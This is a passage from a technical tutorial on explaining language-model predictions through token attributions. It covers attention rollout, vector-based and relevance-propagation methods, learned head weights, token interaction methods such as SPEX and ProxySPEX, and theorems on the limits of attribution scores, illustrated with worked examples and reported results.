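"Not" therefore scores 0.37 at the position of "good", where the model makes its prediction. The second layer adds 0.1 of this, and the other 0.27, or 0.9 × 0.3, arrives in the first layer and stays at that position. The attention weight in the last layer, 0.2, does not include this earlier transfer.

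In the verb experiment, rollout's correlation with the effect of replacing tokens rose through the layers to 0.71 in the last layer, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. The improvement did not carry over to DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews. For that model, Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients instead, and neither raw attention nor rollout had a correlation above 0.13.

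Rollout scores can also mislead in deep networks. If ten more layers like the second followed in the example, the share of "good" would shrink to 0.63 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.22, although each of those layers gives "good" most of the weight. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours early tokens in left-to-right models for this reason. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) describe a more general effect, in which the rows of the rollout matrix become more alike. They measure this by adding up the absolute differences between the two most different rows and halving the result. In the example this measure is 0.63 after two layers and 0.22 after twelve. When it approaches zero, every position has nearly the same scores, so rollout barely distinguishes between them. Biccari and colleagues found that the measure fell with depth in transformers trained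 to predict a person's age from metabolic data. They use rollout to diagnose how attention spreads and do not consider it a faithful attribution.

Rollout leaves out the feed-forward blocks, layer normalisation and the vectors that the attention weights multiply. It also ignores the output, so "Dallas" gets the same score whether the output being explained is "Austin" or "Houston". *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to text-generating models and tested how well it found the relevant words in a question-answering dataset. Rollout's average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method, which manipulates the model's attention.

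### From weights to vectors

The problem of size has a direct remedy, which is to measure the whole vector that position j sends to position t:

score = ‖αₜⱼ vⱼ W_O‖

Here αₜⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ is the vector it multiplies, and W_O is the matrix through which the head writes to the residual stream. With the attention weights held fixed, an attention block's output is exactly the sum of such vectors, apart from constant terms. Holding the weights fixed is the first linear approximation, because they come from a softmax that depends on the tokens.

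*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) compared these value-weighted norms with attention weights alone in machine translation, using 508 German-English sentence pairs in which people had marked the corresponding words. On a six-layer model, the alignment error rate was 48.6% for attention weights, 41.4% for value-weighted norms, and 26.0% for a measure of how much each source word's vector changed the logit of the translated word.

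Their ALTI-Logit method applies this last idea to language models. It multiplies the vector that each position sends to the final position by the output word's column of the final matrix, which gives the number of logits the position adds or subtracts in that layer. It then divides this number among the input tokens according to their shares in the position:

score of token s = Σ over layers and positions (logits added by the position × share of s in the position)

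To estimate each input token's share of a position, the method compares each incoming vector with the attention block's whole output, counts closer vectors as larger contributions, and combines the layers by rollout. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of the next word, "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, so it scores 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

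ALTI-Logit treats the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalisation as constants. It doesn't linearise the feed-forward blocks, and it keeps their logits in a separate term that it doesn't attribute to any token. Some of these logits depend on particular words. For example, Ferrando and colleagues found a feed-forward unit that promotes singular nouns after "this" or "that".

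ALTI-Logit was tested on sentences where grammar dictates which earlier word matters. The score was the average of 1/rank for the highest-ranked such word. On GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, when the subject stood about 16 tokens before the verb, ALTI-Logit scored 0.63, the gradient norm 0.49, a version that ignored mixing 0.42, and a random ranking 0.23. When the deciding word came immediately before the prediction, the version that ignored mixing did better than ALTI-Logit, with 0.66 against 0.54. The gradient norm was best on two other kinds of sentence. These scores measure agreement with grammar rules, and a model could reach the right verb through a different word.

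### Carrying vectors through the feed-forward blocks

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) object in *DecompX* that a share is a single number, while a token's contribution to a position is a vector. The vector's direction matters because a later layer may amplify one direction and ignore another. DecompX therefore splits the vector at every position into one part per input token and carries each part through the network separately, holding attention weights and normalisation constants fixed.

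A feed-forward block needs a further approximation. Each unit applies a non-linear function f to its total input x, and DecompX replaces that function with a straight line through the origin and the actual point:

f(x) ≈ θx, with θ = f(x) / x

Suppose f is a ReLU, "good" sends +3 to a unit and "not" sends −1. The input is 2, the output is 2 and θ is 1, so the tokens keep their contributions of +3 and −1. If "not" sends −4 instead, the input is −1, the output is 0 and θ is 0, so both contributions become 0. They still add up to the correct output, but "not" has a contribution of 0 even though the unit would have output 3 without it.

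DecompX also divides up the constants that the layers add, and continues through the classifier at the top. The scores then add up to the classifier's output for each label, and a token can count for one label and against another.

In their main test, Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in film-review sentences and averaged a BERT classifier's accuracy over different masking levels. DecompX lowered the accuracy to 40.8%, ALTI to 57.7% and integrated gradients to 64.5%. Part of DecompX's lead may come from the set-up. They scored tokens for the gradient methods by vector length, which discards the sign, and gave integrated gradients only ten steps. A better-controlled comparison supports their objection to rollout. Even without the feed-forward blocks, carrying vectors through the layers did better than GlobEnc, which reduces the vectors to lengths in each layer and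 combines those lengths by rollout. They tested only two encoder models, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base.

### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score, which it treats as a quantity of relevance. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its total:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

If two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to a unit with relevance 4, they receive relevances of 6 and −2, which still add up to 4. This property is called conservation. The rule becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the inputs receive 30 and −29 times the unit's relevance, so programs usually add a small constant to the denominator. For the non-linear function, passing all of a unit's relevance back to its total input is equivalent to using the same straight line as DecompX.

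A softmax is harder to handle because each weight depends on all the comparisons, and the weights are nonzero even when every comparison is zero. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers by Achtibat and colleagues, replaces the softmax with its tangent at the actual input. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, adopt this rule and accept that some relevance then goes to a constant term.

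Their method, LTP, passes a vector backwards instead of a quantity of relevance. It begins with the output token's row of the final matrix and works out, layer by layer, which direction at each earlier point would raise that token's logit in the linearised network. At the bottom, the score of token i is

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · tᵢ

where xᵢ is the token's embedding and tᵢ is the direction that reached it. The same backward pass also produces scores for attention heads and feed-forward units. If two methods make the same linear replacements, working backwards or forwards gives the same token scores, but one vector per position is much cheaper than one for every pair of position and token.

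Unlike DecompX, LTP credits tokens for influencing attention weights as well as for the content that attention moves. By default, half the credit in an attention head goes to the vectors it moves, and a quarter goes to each of the two vectors whose comparison sets the attention weight. In current feed-forward blocks, where each unit multiplies a value by a gate, the value and the gate each get half. These proportions are a choice. Jantsch and colleagues found that token scores worked best with 50–70% of the credit on content, while component scores worked best with about 20%.

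To test token scores on Llama 3.1 8B, they first replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors, which should sharply lower the answer's probability. They then zeroed all the other tokens instead, which should preserve it. The table gives the second probability minus the first, summarised over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better.

| Method | Factual sentences | Question answering | Film reviews |
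|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

LTP does best on all three tasks, by the widest margin on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Plain average attention, despite the criticism of it, comes close to LTP on question answering, where the answer is in one place. Rollout does worse than average attention on all three tasks, and worse than random scores on factual sentences.

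Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP's scores for components with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another run and measures the effect. On a task where the model must choose between two names, the methods agreed on 14 of the 20 most important heads out of 1,024. LTP was also over 40 times faster on long texts. But its scores do not add up to the logit, and the normalised gap was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for input times gradient. Jantsch and colleagues expect LTP to be less accurate where components interact strongly.

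### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, return to raw attention weights but don't treat all heads alike. When a model listed the distances of three field goals from a match report, one head put high weight on the three numbers, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θₕ for each head h:

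score of a passage = Σₕ θₕ × (attention from head h to the passage)

The passage can be a single token or a whole sentence. Training used 2,000 examples, each run 32 times with a random half of the tokens hidden from the model. The coefficients were then chosen so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens predicted the probability of the original response. This takes about 64,000 model runs but is done only once per model. Scoring a new text then takes less than half as long as a single forward pass.

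Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the five highest-scoring passages and by checking whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 beat gradient norms and average attention. It performed about as well as a linear model fitted separately to each text, similar to LIME, which needs at least 32 runs per text. AT2 still performed well on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly, and when the training examples came from a general collection of instructions. Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved a model's answers on a dataset full of irrelevant passages.

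AT2 uses one linear formula, with the same coefficients for every input, to estimate the effect of removing text. It does not approximate any individual layer, and it is both trained and tested on the effects of removal. Its success is good evidence that attention weights contain information about which tokens a response depends on, but it is not evidence of how the model used those tokens.

### What the sum leaves out

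Except for AT2, the methods that linearise a network do so for one specific text. The resulting linear model may match the logit of "Austin" exactly, but it uses the attention weights and slopes from the text containing "Dallas". Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" may change all of them, so the old scores cannot be used to calculate the new output.

Adding the paths into one score per token discards more information. In the rollout example, the 0.37 for "not" combined a transfer in the first layer with one in the second, and the total doesn't show what each layer contributed. When contributions can be negative, paths can also cancel. Ferrando and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a sentence in which Yvette and Angie are working together and Yvette decides to give a banana to someone. The earlier "Angie" raised the logit of "Angie" through some heads in the last layers and lowered it through others.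 If the first group added 5 and the second subtracted 3, the token would score 2, the same as in a model where a single head added 2 without opposition. Disabling the opposing heads would change the first model's output but not the second's.

Intermediate results are lost in the same way, because one score for "Dallas" covers both the route through Texas and the direct route to "Austin". DecompX keeps vectors that could help distinguish the routes until its last step, which turns each vector into a number. An attribution graph shows the two routes separately.

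## When tokens act together

A word sometimes matters only in combination with another word, and one score per word cannot express this. Each word had a Shapley value of one half in the classifier that outputs 1 for any review containing "great" or "superb". The scores are equally uninformative if the rule is instead AND, which outputs 1 only if both words are present, or XOR (exclusive or), which outputs 1 if exactly one of them is present.

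### Three rules for two words

The table gives the output for every combination of the two words, and the Shapley values for a review that contains both. The last column is explained below.

| Rule | Neither word | Only "great" | Only "superb" | Both words | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | +1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | −2 |

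Under AND, the word added first changes nothing and the second raises the output by 1, so each word's average contribution is one half, the same as under OR. But deleting one word from the review lowers the output to 0 under AND and leaves it at 1 under OR. Under XOR, the word added first raises the output by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so both words average zero, even though deleting either one would flip the output.

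A linear fit like LIME's has the same problem. If all four versions of the review count equally, both words get a weight of one half under AND and under OR, and only the constant differs. Leave-one-out does separate the three rules, giving each word a score of 0 for OR, 1 for AND and −1 for XOR. However, it gives the same scores as AND to a classifier that adds 1 for each word, where the words do not interact. No other rule that gives one score per word can solve this in general, because the outputs for the three non-empty versions, measured relative to the empty text, are three independent numbers, which two scores cannot encode.

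The missing information is the interaction of the two words:

interaction = v(both) − v("great") − v("superb") + v(neither)

The interaction between two words is the amount by which their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. It is positive for AND, where both words are required, and negative for OR, where either word is enough. Under XOR, each word alone gives an output of 1, but together they cancel, so the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

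*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. Methods that give each word one score credit "never" and "fails" separately with the positive sentiment, although it comes from the double negative they form together.

### Larger groups of tokens

The order of an interaction is the number of tokens in it. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, use a definition from game theory, the Harsanyi dividend, which covers every order. For a set S of tokens it is

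I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × [v(T) − v(∅)]

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, and v(∅) is the output when all tokens are masked. For a single token, this is the effect of adding it to an empty text. For two tokens, it is the interaction in the table. According to *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), one can compute higher orders step by step. The interaction of three tokens is the interaction of two of them when the third is present, minus their interaction when it is absent.

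The model's output for a masked text equals v(∅) plus the interactions of all the groups of tokens that remain in it. Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its tokens, which is why they are the same for OR and AND. Each word's value is ½ in both cases, because under OR it has an effect of 1 alone plus half of a −1 interaction, and under AND it has no effect alone plus half of a +1 interaction. The zero for "good" in "not a good film" is likewise the sum of +2 for the word alone and half of the −4 interaction it shares with "not".

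Researchers also use other interaction indices, which differ in how they treat the rest of the text. Consider a classifier that outputs 1 only if three particular words are all present, and 0 otherwise. Any two of the words have a Harsanyi interaction of 0, because the output stays 0 without the third. The Shapley interaction index averages the pair's interaction over texts with and without the third word, which gives ½. The Shapley-Taylor index, if limited to pairs, divides the three-word effect equally among the three pairs, so each gets ⅓. As with single tokens, the user has to choose a rule for dividing credit.

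The bigger practical problem is the number of possible interactions. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five. Groups of every size total 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. Kang and colleagues put the limit for methods that enumerate interactions at about 20 inputs.

### How SPEX searches for interactions

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, avoids enumeration by assuming that only a few interactions are large. It uses a Fourier transform, which writes the output as a sum of terms that depend on whether the number of unmasked tokens in a group is even or odd:

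f = Σ F(S) × (−1)^(number of unmasked tokens in S)

If a and b again mark the presence of each word with 1 or 0, XOR is ½ − ½(−1)^(a+b), with a single coefficient besides the constant. AND takes four terms:

¼ − ¼(−1)^a − ¼(−1)^b + ¼(−1)^(a+b)

In both cases, multiplying the last coefficient by 4 gives the interaction in the table. Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to noise than Harsanyi dividends because each coefficient is an average of outputs. A dividend for five tokens adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so errors of 0.01 in each could add up to 0.32.

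To find the large coefficients, SPEX chooses masks that let it easily calculate 256 sums, each combining many coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them. SPEX then repeats the runs with certain tokens switched from masked to unmasked or the reverse. A group's coefficient changes sign only if an odd number of its tokens are switched. For the group "never" and "fails", switching "never" alone reverses the sign, but switching both words leaves it unchanged. The pattern of signs over many switches identifies the group. SPEX takes the switches from an error-correcting code, the kind used to send messages over noisy channels, so it can usually identify the group even if a few signs are wrong. It subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other sums that contain it and searches again. The procedure uses three independent sets of sums.

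The number of model runs grows slowly with the length of the text. In their main tests, Kang and colleagues used 21,504 runs for texts with 12 to 36 inputs, 31,488 for those with 93 to 215, and 43,008 for those with about 1,000 to 2,000. They tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. Questions in DROP require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage, and those in HotpotQA require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The inputs were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two datasets. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the model's output that each explanation predicted when inputs were masked at random.

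| Task and input length | SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Interactions matter most in the question-answering tasks, where additive scores miss more than half of the variation in most cases. In the longest film reviews, LIME captures most of what SPEX does. Shapley values did much worse, often with a negative R², but the comparison is unfair because they are designed only to add up to the output for the full text. For short inputs, SPEX had no clear advantage over methods that enumerate interactions. On HotpotQA passages of 16 to 31 sentences, a method that tested every group of up to three reached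 an R² of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. All these figures describe texts with about half of their inputs masked, while people asking for an explanation usually want one for the complete text.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to find out why models fail on a modified trolley problem. The trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. When asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly answered "False" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar wording of the original puzzle.

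Meta's Llama 3.2 3B was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, a remark about not having stretched before pulling the lever. Shapley values were negative for "pulling" and "lever" but positive for the words around them. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. Without the SPEX scores, one would not have expected this improvement, because the remark only adds another reason not to pull the lever.

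### ProxySPEX and later methods

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by using another regularity. When a group of tokens has a large Fourier coefficient, smaller groups within it usually do too. For film reviews and image captions, they took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one token at a time from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

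ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the outputs. Each tree is a small yes-or-no flowchart that corrects the errors of the earlier ones. To represent AND, a tree can check for "great" and then, if it is present, for "superb". The trees build large groups from smaller ones in this way. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients, without running the model again, and keeps the largest.

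Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA passages of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches. ProxySPEX was about as accurate as SPEX but used a tenth of the runs. Its R² was roughly 15% to 25% higher on average than that of LASSO, an additive model that sets many scores to zero. As they added runs, ProxySPEX kept improving after LASSO had stopped.

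The method can miss interactions that contain no smaller ones. The simplest case is XOR, where the output is 1 if exactly one of "great" and "superb" is present and 0 otherwise. The average output is ½ whether or not either word is present, so checking for one word alone doesn't improve a prediction, and a tree built one check at a time may never find the pair. Butler and colleagues saw this problem in simulations with groups of five inputs containing no smaller interactions.

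Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, address a different weakness. ProxySPEX finds the interactions of the trees, not those of the model. Their method, ProxySHAP, estimates the interactions in the trees' errors and adds them back. It also extracts interactions from deep trees much faster. They report lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and other data. But the correction becomes noisy for larger groups, so they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is far greater than n^(k−1), where n is the number of inputs and k is the size of the largest group. For groups of three in a text of 100 tokens, this means far more than 10,000 runs.

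An additive method, which ignores interactions, may be enough for someone who only wants to know which parts of a model matter most. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared one with ProxySPEX on finding the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B needs for arithmetic. The additive method searched all 1,024 heads in 300 runs and did about as well as ProxySPEX, which searched 96 heads in 500 runs. ProxySPEX was at a disadvantage, though, because Butler and colleagues had used 5,000 runs for a search of that size.

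### Why a transformer cannot simply add up its tokens

Interactions in a transformer come partly from its design. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simple transformer cannot represent an additive model like the three-word film classifier. The proof uses texts that repeat a single word. If "perfect" has a weight of 2, an additive model outputs 2 for "perfect", 4 for "perfect perfect" and 6 for three repetitions.

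In the transformer, every occurrence of "perfect" starts with the same embedding, so an attention head computes the same vector at each position. The attention weights add up to one, and a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, however many there are. The feed-forward block therefore receives the same input for one "perfect" as for three. The positions are still identical after the first layer, so the same argument applies to every later layer. The output therefore stays the same when "perfect" is repeated, whereas the additive model requires it to rise by 2 with each repetition. This contradiction arises for all additive models except trivial ones, whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

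The proof assumes that the network has no position embeddings, the vectors that many transformers add to mark each token's position. With them, a network could in principle tell one repetition from three. Leemann and colleagues argue that its feed-forward blocks would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, which they consider infeasible for networks of reasonable size. A start marker before the text also weakens the proof. Each repetition of "perfect" then moves the average further from the marker's vector, but by less each time, so later layers would have to turn these shrinking steps into equal ones.

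To test real models, Leemann and colleagues created texts from ten words with fixed weights and labelled each text according to the sum of its words' weights. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these texts, then tested them on the word "perfect" repeated many times. The outputs barely changed with the number of repetitions, even though these models have position embeddings. Ordinary feed-forward networks learned the additive rule fairly well from the same data. Long repetitions of one word were rare in training, so the test does not show that the transformers failed to learn the rule for typical texts.

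The theorem also does not rule out LIME, whose additive model needs to be accurate only for masked versions of one text. LIME's R² of 0.83 for short film reviews was measured on a DistilBERT classifier, which is a transformer. But the theorem does mean that no single set of word weights can describe a transformer on all texts.

Leemann and colleagues propose the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM, which gives each token two scores. A token's value v is the output the model would give for that token alone. Its importance s determines how much weight this value gets beside other tokens:

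F = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

Suppose "perfect" has a value of 3 and "the" a value of 1, and exp(s) is 4 for "perfect" and 1 for "the". Then "perfect" alone scores 3, and so does "perfect perfect". "The perfect" scores (4 × 3 + 1 × 1) / 5 = 2.6. Adding "the" lowers the output even though its own value is positive, because it takes weight away from "perfect".

When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words from a review, SLALOM predicted the new outputs with up to 70% less error than the next-best method. SLALOM and Shapley values tied on average at ranking words by the effect of deleting them. Leemann and colleagues also argue that SLALOM's two scores for each word, its value and its importance, serve different purposes. Values did agree much better than importances with the word weights of a simple classifier, with average rank correlations of 0.64 and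 0.34. But importances were barely better than values at predicting which words people had marked as relevant.

SLALOM can represent only some interactions between tokens, because its output is a weighted average and always lies between the lowest and highest token values in the text. It can represent OR, where each word alone gives 1 and both together also give 1. It cannot represent AND, where two words with values of 0 would have to produce 1, or XOR, where two words with values of 1 would have to produce 0. For the same reason, it cannot represent a double negative. A real transformer can represent these rules because it applies non-linear functions after the averaging.

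### Does a short list of interactions explain a prediction?

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes the strongest claims for interactions. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) treats large interactions as concepts the network has learned and arranges them in a graph that is supposed to reflect the network's reasoning. The main argument is that a few interactions reproduce the network's output for all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input.

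Part of this claim is true of any function. All 2ⁿ interactions together reproduce the 2ⁿ outputs exactly, even if the outputs are random, so a good match counts as evidence only if the list of interactions is short. Ren and colleagues found that a small share of the interactions had most of the effect in networks trained on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes. In three language models with up to seven billion parameters, interactions between many tokens were usually close to zero. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports similar results for language models, but notes that extracting exact interactions still takes a lot of computation and suggests SPEX and ProxySPEX as practical alternatives.

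Ren and colleagues also prove that interactions must be sparse if three conditions hold. Interactions above some order have no effect, the average output rises as more of the input is visible, and it does not fall too sharply when parts are masked. XOR breaks the second condition, since its average output goes from 0 with no words visible to 1 with one word and back to 0 with both. A long review containing a double negative may still meet that condition, because the average is taken over all masked versions with the same number of visible words.

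The length of the list also depends on which kinds of terms it may contain. Suppose a classifier looks for any of ten synonyms. Harsanyi interactions are all AND relationships, so the list needs 1,023 of them, one for every possible group of the ten words, whereas a single OR relationship would be enough. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) allows both kinds and obtains shorter lists. According to *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025), the method divides the output between AND and OR terms to make the list as sparse as possible. According to the same paper, a little noise in the output can substantially change the interactions of large groups. So a short list may summarize the outputs efficiently without corresponding to units inside the network.

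Ren and colleagues attribute the sparsity to the task, not to the network's architecture or internal features. This makes the result more general, but it weakens the case for calling the list the network's reasoning, because two networks with the same outputs on all masked texts would have the same interactions even if they computed those outputs differently. We could not tell from a strong interaction between "capital" and "Dallas", any more than from single-token scores, whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step or what it would answer for "Oakland". *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) argues that large interactions usually recur in other inputs. That would make them more useful than a description of one text, but they would still only describe what the network responds to and not how it computes the response.

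A list of interactions is also hard to read. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 Fourier coefficients to preserve ProxySPEX's accuracy on film reviews and captioned images. Each coefficient concerns an even or odd number of tokens, which few people would find natural, and converting one into AND relationships can add several more entries to the list. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are difficult for people to interpret, as do Kang and colleagues.

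Some evidence suggests that the largest interactions in the list can make sense to people. For a HotpotQA passage of 128 sentences, the largest three-sentence interaction that SPEX found was exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that such annotations are sets of sentences that do not indicate how the sentences combine. The match confirms that SPEX found the relevant sentences, but not that people would recognise or understand the interaction between them. Reading only the few largest interactions makes the explanation easier to follow, but the reported accuracy applies to the much longer list.

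## What token scores provably cannot tell

The words "great" and "superb" have the same Shapley values whether a classifier combines them by OR or by AND, so you can't tell from the scores what deleting one of them would do. Several theorems show that such limits are general. Each assumes that a method's scores have certain properties, such as completeness, and proves that something about the network can't be determined from the scores.

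### One score for two opposite behaviours

Consider a model with a single input x. We want to explain its output at x = 1, with x = 0 as the baseline. One possible model is f(x) = x. Another, g, rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls to 1:

g(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and g(x) = 2 − x after that

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness requires the scores to add up to this change, so the only input gets a score of 1 for both functions. For g, integrated gradients gets this score by averaging a slope of 3 over the first half of the path and −1 over the second. But if x increases to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.9. If x were a loan applicant's income, the applicant could not tell from a score of 1 whether earning more would help.

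Two functions can also be identical near the input but have different scores. Suppose h falls from 2 at the baseline to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and equals x from there on. Near the input, h is identical to f, but its score is 1 − 2 = −1.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. They imagine someone who sees the scores for one input and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model, for example that the output rises when a certain feature increases slightly, or that it falls. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of accepting the second when that one is true. Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets ½ for each, and someone who always picks the second hypothesis gets 0 and 1. The two rates always add up to 1 for a person who ignores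 the scores. According to the theorem, using the scores of any complete and linear method is no improvement:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Both rates are for the worst case among all models that fit the hypothesis. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. This is narrower than the meaning in the axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues. Integrated gradients and the usual form of Shapley values are both complete and linear.

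The theorem assumes that the feature takes continuous values around the input and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes being considered. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in the chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

The proof uses the same construction as h. Given any behaviour near the input and any target score, we attach a straight piece that leads from this neighbourhood towards the baseline. Changing the slope of this piece changes the output at the baseline but nothing near the input, so by completeness some slope gives exactly the target score. Adding up such functions extends the proof to many features, because linearity lets us set each feature's score separately. Two models can therefore have the same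 scores even though one's output rises near the input and the other's falls, and no rule based on the scores can tell them apart.

A positive score therefore does not guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not guarantee that changing the feature would have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to researchers studying clinical trials who concluded from Shapley values near zero that some criteria for admitting patients had no effect on a measure of survival. That conclusion may be correct, but the theorem shows that the scores were not enough to establish it.

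The plain gradient does distinguish f from g, because its value at the input is 1 for f and −1 for g. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always succeeds at this kind of task if the changes are small enough, whereas complete and linear methods can fail however small the changes are, because their scores also depend on the distant baseline. The gradient missed the input's effect in the saturation example, but there the question was how far the output had moved from the baseline. Here the question is how the output would change next. A score of 1 for g is correct for the first question and misleading only for the second.

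### From the worst case to the average

A worst-case theorem needs only one awkward model for each hypothesis, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study the average over a family of very simple functions. One member of the family is

f(x) = ax² − x

where a is a random number from the standard normal distribution. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is a collection of values with a mean of 0 and a mean square of ½. The output is a − 1 at the input and averages a/2 over the baseline, so the score is a/2 − 1. The slope at the input is 2a − 1. For a = 1, the score is −½ and the slope is +1. The signs disagree whenever a lies between ½ and 2, which happens about 29% of the time. For this family and baselines like this one, the proof puts the share of wrong signs between 25% and 50%.

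They also tested trained networks on five tables of data, including credit approvals and the origins of wines, and on three collections of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. This gave them the true answers to two questions: whether increasing the feature raised the output more than decreasing it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

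Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular program for estimating Shapley values, predicted the answers little better than chance in almost all cases. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. No method clearly beat chance on the images. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with each feature's lowest value, but nothing indicated in advance which baseline would suit a task. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for the tabular data were simple enough for a slope to predict nearby outputs well.

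These results confirm that the problem affects trained networks as well as specially constructed ones, though none of the datasets contained text. They are less damaging to integrated gradients and Shapley values than they seem, since both questions concern small changes near the input, which local methods are designed for. The image test was also hard for any method because each feature was a single pixel, which rarely matters much.

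Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly by running it on many changed inputs. If there is a limit to how steep the function can be, a large change in output cannot be confined to an arbitrarily small region of inputs, so each random input has some minimum chance of revealing it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a success rate above 90%. The number of runs required grows exponentially with the number of features.

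Direct queries to a language model can take one run or impractically many, depending on the question. Finding out whether the model would answer "Sacramento" if "Oakland" replaced "Dallas" takes one run. Trying every token from a vocabulary of 50,000 in that position takes 50,000 runs, and trying every pair of tokens in two positions takes 2.5 billion. Leave-one-out scores are also direct queries, and because they generally don't add up to the total change, the theorem does not apply to them.

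### From continuous inputs to tokens

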